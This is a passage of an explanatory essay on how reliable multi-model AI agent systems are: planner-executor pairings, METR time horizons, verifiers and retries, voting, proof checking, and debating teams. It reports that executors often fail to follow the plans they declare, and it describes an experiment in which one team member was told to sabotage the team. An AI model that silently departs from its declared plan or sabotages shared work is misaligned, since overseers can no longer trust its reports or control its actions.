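Three of the six rows provide little evidence about the composition rule. The DeepSeek scores are all within four points of each other, so neither model is clearly stronger. GPT-4o was no better than GPT-4o-mini at planning for the smaller executor. In the GPT-5 row, the larger model was the worse executor with both planners. If we treat GPT-5-nano as the strong executor, based on its scores, $T$ changes from +0.15 to −0.15.

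The other three rows point in different directions, and all are noisy. The standard error of $T$ is about 0.2 for the Qwen row and about 0.4 for the GAIA row. For the Gemini row, it is about 0.2 if the spreads that Dong and colleagues publish are standard errors, and about 0.09 if they are standard deviations (the paper uses both terms). If they are standard deviations, the Gemini row rules out the O-ring rule; otherwise, no row does.

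PEAR also has scores for a third Gemini planner, which show more of the pattern:

| Planner | Executor Gemini 2.0 Flash | Executor Gemini 2.5 Flash | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29.6 | 33.8 | 1.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.8 | 64.4 | 1.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.6 | 69.0 | 1.42 |

The better executor improved results only a little with the weakest planner and much more with the other two. A plan with the wrong instructions fails however well the executor carries it out. The pattern looks like a weak link for the weakest planner and like the O-ring rule for the stronger ones.

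The GAIA result instead comes from the orchestrator relying less on its sub-agents. With reasoning on, it made an average of 1.1 tool calls per question, down from 2.7, so the sub-agents' quality had fewer chances to affect the score. A strong planner can make up for weak executors by giving them less to do. The orchestrator still needed some of its sub-agents, since removing the web searcher cut the GAIA score from 23.0 to 13.3 percent.

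### Mixed pairs on the web

Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues (2026), in *Does The Way You Plan Matter?*, tested all nine planner-executor pairings of three models on 158 web tasks, chosen because an agent without a separate planner had failed them in all 25 attempts. The planner wrote one plan from the goal and a screenshot of the first page. The executor then saw each page as it changed and could take up to 30 actions. Each pair made five attempts per task with each of four plan formats, such as a checklist or a narrative.

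Zambrano and colleagues report the percentage of tasks a pair solved at least once in five attempts, and how consistently it solved those tasks. Multiplying the two gives the average success rate. The table below gives the percentage of tasks solved at least once, followed by the average success rate, both averaged over the four plan formats.

| Executor | Planner GPT-4.1-mini | Planner Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Planner Gemini 2.5 Flash |
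|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 4.8 / 2.3 | 5.4 / 2.2 | 5.1 / 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 5.7 / 2.1 | 3.7 / 2.7 | 4.3 / 1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.0 / 4.2 | 7.3 / 4.1 | 7.3 / 4.1 |

Counting tasks solved at least once, mixed pairs did as well as or better than the uniform pair with the same executor. The best single result, 10.7 percent, came from GPT-4.1-mini planning for Gemini. But mixing did not raise average success, which was 3.0 percent for uniform pairs and 2.8 percent for mixed pairs. The highest average for any pair and format was about 5.5 percent, from Gemini working from its own narrative plans, compared with about 5.0 percent for GPT-4.1-mini planning for Gemini.

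Mixing therefore made attempts more varied but not more reliable. Variety is much more valuable when a system can pick out a successful attempt from several than when it has only one attempt.

The choice of executor also mattered far more than the choice of planner. With every planner, Gemini averaged about 4 percent as executor, and the other two executors stayed below 3 percent. In PEAR, by contrast, Dong and colleagues found that a weak planner did more damage than a weak executor.

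### Kremer's predictions and the grids

Kremer's theory makes two predictions for these grids: equals should work together, and the best should work in the later stages.

Kremer predicts that the two uniform pairs will have a higher total score than the two mixed pairs. This holds for the two Gemini Flash models in PEAR, where the totals are 94.0 and 74.7. For Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o in An and colleagues' system, both totals are 110.3, so matching makes no difference. On the web tasks, the mixed pairs have the higher total for all three combinations of models if one success in five attempts is enough, but the uniform pairs have the higher total for two of the three when scored by average success.

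The second prediction fails in PEAR and on GAIA, where the strong model helped more as planner than as executor. It fits the web tasks and most of An and colleagues' results, where the executor mattered more.

Kremer's argument for putting the best worker last assumes that workers notice and discard ruined items, so it doesn't apply when errors are silent. A bad plan can look just like a good one, and the executor then carries it out in full. If nothing is discarded, both stages run every time, and success is the planner's quality multiplied by the executor's, whichever comes first. The strong model then belongs in the role where it raises quality by the larger factor, which depends on the jobs and not on their order.

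Departures from a plan are also hard to notice, because checking only whether a task succeeded does not reveal them. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three models declare a plan and pass it to a general-purpose executor. The share of runs that carried out the declared steps in order ranged from 12 percent, for one model on software repair, to 68 percent, for another on web tasks. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, executors almost never followed plans of eight or more steps. An executor that ignores the plan loses the benefit of a good planner, though it may also avoid a bad planner's mistakes.

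Later stages can shrink or enlarge an early change. Nilayam and Nayak (2026), in *QUIVER*, measure this by dividing the change in a stage's output by the change in its input and averaging over many runs. Two links in one company's pipeline had averages slightly above 1, even though 52 to 65 percent of changes shrank. Another 12 to 23 percent grew by more than half, some of them about sevenfold. For example, changing one word in a search query could bring back different documents. A changed answer may be just as good, so a high ratio doesn't necessarily mean a worse result. Still, the findings suggest that a planner's small mistake usually matters little but occasionally changes the course of the whole run.

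Whether failed work can easily be retried affects which role needs the stronger model. If a planner can detect failed work and order it again, an executor that succeeds 60 percent of the time reaches 94 percent in three independent attempts, and one that succeeds 90 percent of the time reaches 99.9. Upgrading the executor therefore raises success by half with one attempt but by only 7 percent with three. Repeating a bad plan doesn't help, so it is better to use the stronger model as the planner. If the planner writes one plan and never sees the results, only the executor can detect a problem and try something else.

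This would explain the split between the experiments. The planner matters more in PEAR and on GAIA, where it sees the results, while the executor matters more on the web tasks and in most of An and colleagues' pairings, where the planner finishes before the work begins. A planner that reviews results works at both an early and a late stage, so its importance is closer to Kremer's second prediction than it first appears. The same applies to the verifier in *Dr. MAS*.

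No experiment has tested this explanation directly, but one in PEAR comes close. Dong and colleagues removed the record of earlier steps from both models, then restored it to the planner alone. This raised task success by 11 to 34 points across nine planner-executor pairs. Giving the executor its own record as well changed the score by less than 5 points in seven of the nine pairs and raised it by about 10 in the other two. In those two, the planner was Gemini 2.5 Pro and the executor was either the same model or another Gemini model.

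Price can also be a reason to put the stronger model in one role rather than the other. An and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-7B as both planner and executor. Upgrading either one to GPT-4o-mini produced the same score, 50.5 percent, but the full set of tasks cost $1.91 with the better planner and $5.31 with the better executor, because planning used only about a fifth of the tokens.

Searching over all the roles can cut costs further. *Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model* (Cai, Xian and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that jointly chooses a prompt and a model for each agent, drawing on five Qwen and DeepSeek models. Across five benchmarks, the mixed team averaged 70.4 percent, against 69.8 for the best team that used the most expensive model throughout, and it cost 85 percent less to run. Its lead came mainly from one mathematics benchmark, and the two teams had different prompts,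 so the result is better evidence for the saving than for higher quality. On programming problems, a team using only DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the most expensive model, scored 35.1 percent, while one using only the cheaper DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 41.2. A developer who ranks models by price or overall score may therefore put the wrong one in the critical role.

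## Do errors multiply over long chains of steps, or can checking and retrying stop them?

The steps of an agent that works alone for hours also form a chain, because each step builds on earlier ones. Under the O-ring rule, an agent that gets 99 percent of its steps right completes 100 steps without an error in $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 percent, of its attempts, and 500 steps in less than 1 percent. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, the error rate is constant and nothing repairs a mistake. The last assumption matters most, because checking each step and retrying it once if it fails can raise the success rate over 100 steps from 37 to 99 percent.

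### The half-life of an agent

The most widely used data on long tasks come from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on software tasks and measured how each AI model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. The horizon measures task difficulty, and an agent that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than a person.

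Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need. Survival analysts call this chance the hazard. If it is constant, success decays like a radioactive substance, and the 50 percent horizon $T_{50}$ is the half-life:

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}.$$

This is the O-ring rule applied to minutes instead of steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50 percent chance of finishing one day's work has a 25 percent chance of finishing two days' work. As in Kremer's waiter example, the result is the same whether we count an hour's work as one task or six.

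The formula also predicts horizons at other success rates. The 80 percent horizon should be $\ln 0.8 / \ln 0.5$, or about a third, of the 50 percent horizon. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured 80 percent horizon was 15 minutes and the 50 percent horizon was 59 minutes. That ratio is about a quarter, which Ord considers close enough given the noise. The 99 percent horizon should be about a seventieth of the 50 percent horizon. If horizons double every seven months, as they did in METR's data up to early 2025, agents would reach 99 percent reliability on tasks of a given length about four years after they reach 50 percent.

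Horizons have grown a lot since then. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the horizon at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The 95 percent interval for the second figure is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

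METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses a new set of tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about how long people need for each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. But if the human times are off by as much as one person's time differs from another's, every horizon could be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

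### Does the chance of failure change during a task?

In February 2026 Ord gave up the constant hazard. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, relies on a new analysis of METR's data that uses the Weibull distribution,

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^{\kappa}},$$

where $s$ sets the time scale and $\kappa$ sets how the hazard changes. At $\kappa = 1$ it is constant, below 1 it falls as the task goes on, and above 1 it rises. The estimates were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon, the choice matters a great deal at both ends:

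| | Constant hazard ($\kappa = 1$) | Falling hazard ($\kappa = 0.6$) |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a 24-hour task | 25% | 35% |
| Success on a 48-hour task | 6% | 20% |
| Longest task with 99% success | 10 minutes | 37 seconds |

METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve and gives 99 percent horizons about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that nobody knows how long a task current agents can complete with 99 percent reliability.

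However, the average hazard can fall with task length even if an agent doesn't become less likely to fail as it works, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose that an agent has a constant hazard within each task, with a half-life of 30 minutes on half of all tasks and 8 hours on the other half. It then completes 58 percent of one-hour tasks. If the hazard were also the same across tasks, it would complete 34 percent of two-hour tasks. Instead it completes 45 percent, and the average success curve flattens, because nearly all the tasks it completes at that length are of the easier kind.

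Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that this problem affects any curve of the shape METR fits. The curve sets a lower limit on $\kappa$ within tasks but no upper limit, so it can never rule out a rising hazard. It is also consistent with a constant hazard, unless the 80 percent horizon is more than a quarter of the 50 percent horizon, as Zhao's estimates for o3 and GPT-5 imply. In a simulation where the hazard was constant within every task, fitting a single Weibull curve gave a $\kappa$ of 0.53, lower than the values that convinced Ord.

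Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the hazard is constant. If it is, two runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of a two-hour task of the same kind, so the chance that both short runs succeed should equal the chance that the long run does. If the hazard rises during a task, the long run is less likely to succeed than the pair of short runs. In general, the chance that two runs of length $t$ both succeed is $S(2^{1/\kappa}\,t)$, so comparing it with the single-run curve $S(t)$ gives an estimate of $\kappa$.

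Zhao applied this method to METR's public data and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. For the five strongest models in the older of two datasets, the 95 percent intervals point to a rising hazard. The same was true for nine of ten strong models in the newer dataset, but for none of them when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people on. The method also assumes that long tasks have the same mix of easy and hard tasks as short ones, which the data cannot confirm.

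Even a clear result could mean either that errors accumulate during a task or that the difficulty for an AI model grows faster than the time a person needs. Researchers would have to test the same task at several lengths to distinguish between these explanations.

### What a model does after its first mistake

One experiment in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) comes close to that. Models were given a list that assigns a number to each of many five-letter words. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and a longer version only adds turns.

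All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. With 99 percent accuracy on every turn, reaching that point would have taken 69 turns. Some of the difference comes from the first turn being easier. The total starts at zero, so the model only has to look up a number.

Accuracy also kept falling in later turns. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the conversation record to make a chosen share of the model's earlier answers wrong. The more errors the record contained, the more new errors the model made at turn 100, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models learn to predict how a text is likely to continue, and after a record full of mistakes, more mistakes may be the likely continuation. Very large models, with over 200 billion parameters, stayed almost perfectly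 accurate after a long correct record but still made more mistakes after seeing wrong answers.

Self-conditioning makes an agent that has just made a mistake less likely to get the next steps right, which matters when the agent could still recover. It cannot explain the first mistake, because the record contains no errors before then, so it doesn't affect the success rate on tasks that a single error ruins.

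Models that reason at length before answering did not show the effect. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on stayed equally accurate even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. For models without reasoning, deleting the earlier turns helped, but asking the model to check its own answers did not fully solve the problem.

Reasoning also let models carry out many more steps in a single turn. With at least 80 percent accuracy, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5 made about one mistake in 10,000 steps and Claude one in 1,900. Sinha and colleagues give the general formula for the number of steps $H$ that a model completes with probability $s$ when its accuracy per step is $p$:

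$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

With 99 percent accuracy per step, a model has a 50 percent chance of completing a task of 69 steps. With 99.9 percent accuracy, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps. On a test of single steps, that gain of 0.9 percentage points would look as if progress had nearly stopped.

### Checking every step or only the result

A verifier can break the chain of errors by rejecting a bad output so that the system tries again. If the verifier never errs and the attempts are independent, the rule for parts in parallel applies, and $k$ attempts succeed with probability

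$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

A model that is right 5 percent of the time reaches 40 percent with 10 attempts and 99.4 percent with 100.

For a chain of $n$ steps with a check after each one, the chance is $\big(1-(1-p)^k\big)^n$. The steps are still in series, but each step is now a group of parallel attempts. The table compares ways to run 100 steps with an accuracy of 99 percent each:

| Method | Success | Steps run on average |
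|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no check | 37% | 100 |
| Check the result, repeat everything once if it is wrong | 60% | 163 |
| Check every step, repeat it once if it is wrong | 99% | 101 |
| Run the chain three times, need two correct results | 30% | 300 |
| Run every step three times, need two correct results | 97% | 300 |

The placement of checks matters far more than the number of repetitions. If one step in a 100-step chain is wrong, a system that checks after each step can keep the other 99, while one that checks only at the end discards them. Voting on whole runs even lowers the success rate, because most runs contain an error.

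Real attempts are not independent, though. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave a model from that year up to 250 attempts at problems from real software projects. It solved 15.9 percent of them with one attempt and 56 percent when any correct attempt counted, compared with 43 percent for the best single-attempt system at the time. If every attempt at every problem had had an independent 15.9 percent chance of success, 27 attempts would have solved 99 percent of the problems. But the model could solve some problems easily and others hardly ever.

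METR reports the same pattern in agents. On tasks of about 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed third, three attempts with a perfect check would solve 62.5 percent of all these tasks, and more attempts could not raise that above about 67 percent. If every task instead had a 50 percent chance of success on each independent attempt, three attempts would solve 87.5 percent. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), which similarly found that all of a model's runs on a task ended the same way in 83 percent of cases, compared with about 60 percent expected if runs were independent.

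Retrying therefore works best against random slips. When a model lacks an ability that the task needs, another attempt mostly repeats the failure.

### When the verifier accepts wrong answers

Now suppose that the verifier accepts every right answer but also a share $f$ of wrong ones, and that the system stops at the first answer the verifier accepts. Each attempt yields an accepted right answer with probability $p$ and an accepted wrong answer with probability $(1-p)f$. The accuracy of accepted answers is therefore

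$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}.$$

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula. With $p = 0.05$ and $f = 0.02$, accepted answers are right 72 percent of the time, whether the system needed one attempt or a thousand. More attempts only make it more likely that the verifier accepts something:

| Attempts allowed | Right, perfect verifier | Right, $f = 0.02$ | Wrong but accepted, $f = 0.02$ |
|---|---|---|---|
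| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 1.9% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 37.0% | 14.1% |
| 50 | 92.3% | 70.4% | 26.8% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 72.4% | 27.5% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 72.5% | 27.5% |

With few attempts, the model is the weak part, and the two verifiers do about equally well. As the number of attempts grows, the verifier becomes the weak part. It is in series with the attempts, like the selector in a redundant group.

The formula is simpler in odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

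$$\text{odds after the check} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1}{f}.$$

A verifier that accepts 2 percent of wrong answers multiplies the odds that an accepted answer is correct by 50, from 1:19 to about 2.6:1, or 72 percent. Even with unlimited attempts, the final odds therefore depend on the model's accuracy multiplied by a factor set by the verifier. Doubling the model's accuracy to 10 percent raises the final accuracy to 85 percent, and halving the verifier's error rate raises it to 84 percent. Only a perfect verifier makes the model's accuracy irrelevant, provided that the model's accuracy is above zero and attempts take no time or compute.

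Accepted answers are least reliable on hard problems. If the model is right once in a thousand attempts, only about 5 percent of the answers the same verifier accepts are correct. A system that keeps trying until something passes will solve the easy problems early, and its later attempts will mostly produce wrong answers to hard problems it would otherwise have left unanswered.

*Inference Scaling fLaws* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found this in practice on two sets of programming problems whose tests missed some errors. Weaker models also produced more wrong programs that passed the tests, so $f$ was worse for the models that needed the most retries. Even with unlimited attempts, these models could not match the accuracy that a sufficiently strong model reached in one. When a wrong answer was treated as worse than no answer, the best number of attempts was sometimes below ten.

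### A million steps without an error

Voting can replace a verifier if the steps are small enough. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) had language models solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes $2^{20} - 1$, or 1,048,575, moves, and their system, MAKER, made all of them correctly.

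MAKER asks for each move in a separate call, so no call sees a long record of earlier work. Several calls answer the same question, and a move wins once it is a set number of votes ahead. Suppose each call is right with probability $p$, errors are independent, and all wrong votes go to the same rival move. Then the right move wins a lead of $m$ votes first with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^m}.$$

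If each call is 99.8 percent accurate, the chance of making a million correct moves without voting is practically zero. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes raises that chance to about 1.5 percent, and requiring a lead of three raises it to about 99 percent. Each extra vote of lead divides the error rate per step by about 500, while the number of calls grows only in proportion to the lead, so a modest amount of voting can offset a very large number of steps.

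In the experiment, a move won once it led by three votes. After the first three rounds of voting, the number of undecided moves fell exponentially to zero, so nearly all of the cost came from those first rounds. A simpler rule, in which the first move to get three votes wins, also produced no errors.

A few moves took far more votes than the others, which suggests that the models tended to make the same mistake on them. Voting cannot fix a mistake that a model makes more than half the time, because more votes make the wrong move more likely to win, and one such move would have spoiled the run. Meyerson and colleagues therefore discarded answers with warning signs, such as unusual length or a wrong format, before counting the votes.

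The puzzle suited this method unusually well. A known procedure gives exactly one correct next move, a short description of the pegs contains all the information a call needs, and a program can immediately check whether two answers match. In software work, by contrast, two correct programs may look completely different, and nobody can list the steps in advance. METR describes a typical long task as debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. MAKER's result shows that a large number of steps is not an obstacle in itself, but it provides little evidence about tasks where finding the next step is the hard part.

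### Proof checkers

The program Lean is a nearly perfect verifier for mathematics. It checks a formal proof line by line and rejects it if any step does not follow. A long proof is a series system, since one false step can invalidate the conclusion, but an AI model can use Lean to test each part as it goes and retry the parts that fail.

The verifier must be this strict when correct attempts are rare. For 99 percent of accepted answers to be right, the fraction of wrong answers it accepts, $f$, must be below about $p/99$, where $p$ is the chance that an attempt is correct. If a model finds a correct proof once in 10,000 attempts, the verifier may accept only about one in a million wrong proofs. Ordinary software tests rarely come near that rate, but a sound proof checker can.

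A sign error can survive several readings by people or models because the surrounding text still looks right, but the proof checker Lean would reject a step that depended on it. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model and withdrew three the next day over a sign error, according to *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026). *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, 2026) reports that about 45 percent of the papers came with computer-checkable code.

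Proof checking also works for chains of steps so long that they should fail without it. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) describes how dozens of AI agents under human direction produced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long, and the work exposed mostly minor errors in it.

Errors can still enter when a model translates a theorem into a formal statement. Lean confirms only that the proof establishes the statement in the file, so if the translation is wrong, the check passes and the result is still wrong. A person or another reliable component therefore has to read the definitions and the final statement, which is much less work than reading the proof.

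Most other work has weaker checks. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November update, models did worse on tasks that call for judgement than on coding. The models also designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. METR also notes that agents do substantially worse when people assess all of their work than when a program scores it, so automatic scoring accepts some work that a careful reader would reject.

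Weak checking could partly explain why horizons are shorter in practice. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The internal work is also messier than METR's tasks, so weak checking is only one possible cause of the gap.

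### Finding a fault and repairing it

A verifier helps only if the system can do something better after a rejection. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (Rahman, 2026) separates the ability to reject bad work from the ability to improve on it, using a pipeline built on the model GLM-5.2. One stage makes a decision about a consumer complaint, a second audits the evidence and the decision, and a third handles cases that need escalation. Rahman ran 60 complaints through the pipeline four times, once with the original evidence and three times with evidence damaged by lossy compression, missing items or contradictory information.

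The audit detected the damage in all 141 of its readable reports on damaged evidence, but six of those reports also gave false assurance. The escalation stage repaired none of the 112 damaged cases for which it produced readable output. These figures come from labels in the model's own outputs in a single run, so they describe this pipeline's behavior and do not measure how well audits work in general.

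Detecting a loss is easier than repairing it, because a reader can notice that a document is missing without knowing what it contained. By the data-processing inequality, a stage that receives only the damaged evidence cannot restore what was lost. Rahman therefore leaves open whether a pipeline with retrieval or human review would recover.

In the same experiment, a verifier that checked whether each output had the required format made matters worse. Outputs based on damaged evidence passed 72 percent of the time, while those based on the original evidence passed only 48 percent. Passing the check therefore multiplied the odds that the evidence was sound by about 0.67, whereas a useful check would have raised them. A developer who tracked only the rate of valid outputs would have concluded that damaging the evidence improved the system.

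Detection and repair are themselves in series. If an agent errs on a share $e$ of steps, detects a share $d$ of its errors and repairs a share $r$ of those it detects, the error rate that remains is

$$e\,(1 - d\,r).$$

Over 100 steps with a 1 percent error rate per step, an agent that detects every error but repairs none succeeds 37 percent of the time, although it can stop and report the problem. If it also repairs 80 percent of the errors it detects, the success rate rises to 82 percent. If it detects only half of its errors and repairs 80 percent of those, the success rate is 55 percent. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth of time horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, which correspond to a lower $e$ and a higher $d\,r$.

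## Do teams of different models do better than their best member?

When several models can each attempt a whole job, a strong one can in principle make up for a weak one. The team beats its best member only if another member is right on some questions that the best one gets wrong, and the team uses that member's answer. Models that discuss a question as equals often don't use the correct member's answer. Teams tend to do better when a separate component tests the answers or sends each question to the model most likely to solve it.

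### Two standards and a ceiling

Psychologists say a team shows weak synergy when it does better than the average of its members working alone, and strong synergy when it does at least as well as its best member. Researchers who test models also use a ceiling, the share of questions that at least one member answers correctly alone. A team would reach this ceiling if it picked the right member on every question.

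In the version of the research assistant where search (0.6) and analysis (0.9) can each answer alone, weak synergy begins above 0.75 and strong synergy at 0.90. If the two fail independently, the assistant can score at most 0.96. An assistant that scores 0.85 has weak synergy, but its developer would do better to use the analysis model alone.

### One expert among four

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models reach strong synergy when nobody assigns them roles. Four models answered alone, shared their answers and discussed them for four rounds. Each then gave a final answer, and the majority answer became the team's.

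In the first set of tasks, the team members were copies of two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. They ranked 15 items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or at sea, or ranked four candidates for student president. One member, the expert, received all the information behind the correct ranking. The table gives the average error, where the error of a ranking is the total number of places its items are from their correct positions.

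| Task | Expert alone | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Team of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Sea | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Student president | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

A team can do worse than its best member because it fails to identify that expert or because it fails to use the expert's knowledge. On the moon and sea tasks, telling the team which member was the expert barely helped, so almost the whole shortfall came from not using the expert. On the student president task, it removed a little under half of the shortfall. Discussion did little harm, since four experts together did about as well as one alone.

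The instructions did not cause the team's shortfall either. They required the team to adopt the expert's whole ranking and change it only for a specific reason. An automatic search for better instructions on the moon task cut the team's error from 23.2 to 16.8, still above the expert's 13.6 in that test. The instructions it found required the other members to copy the expert exactly, which left little to discuss.

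Compromise may explain why teams lost the expert's advantage. In the transcripts, when the expert defended a ranking, other members often proposed a position halfway between the expert's and their own. On the moon and student president tasks, teams that compromised more fell further behind their expert (correlations of 0.55 and 0.69), and teams that deferred more to the expert stayed closer. The sea task showed the same tendency, but too weakly to rule out chance. In earlier research that Pappu and colleagues cite, human teams matched their expert once they knew who the expert was.

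### Does a team average its members?

In a team of $n$ members that averages their views, each view has a weight of $1/n$. Suppose the expert correctly puts an item in 2nd place and the three others put it in 10th. The average is 8th, so the team is six places off. If every non-expert is off by $e$ in the same direction, the average is off by

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)e,$$

which is half of $e$ with two members, three quarters with four and seven eighths with eight. The experiments agree with this at least in direction: teams of eight fell further behind their expert than teams of four or two on all three ranking tasks.

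Averaging also limits the damage that one bad member can do. In another experiment, one member received the worst possible ranking and instructions to sabotage the team, but the team's ranking got only slightly worse. The team would have done as badly as the saboteur under the minimum rule, and a team with an expert would have matched the expert under the maximum rule. The average therefore fits the ranking tasks best of the three simple rules, although the final majority vote also gives some protection against a saboteur.

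On questions with a single right answer, the pattern is different. Pappu and colleagues gave teams of four different models 100 questions from each of five tests: MMLU Pro (academic subjects), GPQA Diamond (difficult science), SimpleQA (short facts), Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) and MATH-500. The best members included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Here the expert changed from question to question, and the researchers used the answer key to name it. The scores are percentages:

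| Test | Members' average | Best member | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 77.3 | 86.5 | 86.0 | 86.0 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 67.3 | 78.0 | 76.0 | 83.0 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 38.3 | 52.0 | 51.0 | 60.0 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 17.6 | 29.0 | 28.0 | 36.0 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 51.0 | 73.5 | 63.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |

The published scores support a weaker claim than the paper's summary, which says that teams fall 6.3 to 41.1 percent short of their best member even when they know who that is. Those percentages compare the ceiling with teams that did *not* know the expert. On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, the ceiling was 47.5 and these teams scored 28.0, a shortfall of 41.1 percent. The same teams scored only 0.5 to 2 points below the best single model on four tests, which is well within the margin of error for 100 questions,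 and 10.5 points below it on MATH-500.

Teams that knew which member was the expert beat the best single model on four of the five tests, but they had help from the answer key. They still fell 3.7 to 24.2 percent short of the ceiling. Part of that gap may be unavoidable, because the ceiling on multiple-choice questions also includes lucky guesses.

On four of the five tests, the best-member rule fits much better than the average, and on MATH-500 the team scored about halfway between the two. Finding the expert also mattered more than in the ranking tasks, probably because models can compromise between two rankings but not between two answers to a factual question. Telling the team which member was the expert added 7 to 12 points on four tests, and on three of those the gain was larger than the gap that remained. Discussion also helped the strongest member persuade the rest. On Humanity's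 Last Exam, a majority vote without discussion scored 14 percent, half the team's score after discussion.

### Teams of agents on longer tasks

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations of nine models, on six benchmarks that require tools and many steps. Members of an independent team work separately, and the system joins their outputs. A centralised team has an orchestrator that assigns and checks the work, members of a decentralised team debate with each other, and a hybrid team combines an orchestrator with debate. In the main experiments, all members of a team ran the same model, so the single agent was also the best member. Teams and single agents had the same total budget.

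On average, teams did 0.3 percent worse than single agents, but results varied widely. Centralised teams raised the score on financial analysis from 34.9 to 63.1 percent, a relative gain of 80.8 percent. Independent teams lowered the score on crafting tasks in the game Minecraft from 56.8 to 17.0 percent, a relative loss of 70.0 percent. In the financial tasks, one agent could read company filings while another followed the news. Crafting an object takes a few steps in a fixed order, which a single agent could complete in three turns. A team used part of its budget to have one agent look up the recipe and another check an inventory that every agent could already see.

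The study's best-known figures are that independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 and centralised teams by a factor of 4.4. These are estimates, based on records of the agents' work, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. They can't be ratios of failure rates, because single agents already failed on 53.4 percent of tasks. Independent teams failed on 63.0 percent, or 1.18 times as many, and centralised teams on 53.7 percent. Central checking therefore reduced failures, but by far less than the amplification figures suggest. Error amplification also had no significant effect of its own once the analysis included other measures of coordination.

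Kim and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts performance from the model, the task and the way the team works. It explained about 37 percent of the variation in performance on held-out configurations ($R^2 = 0.373$). A version with only model capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 0.360, so the detailed measures of coordination added almost nothing. The formula was better at choosing between arrangements, and picked the best one for 87 percent of held-out configurations.

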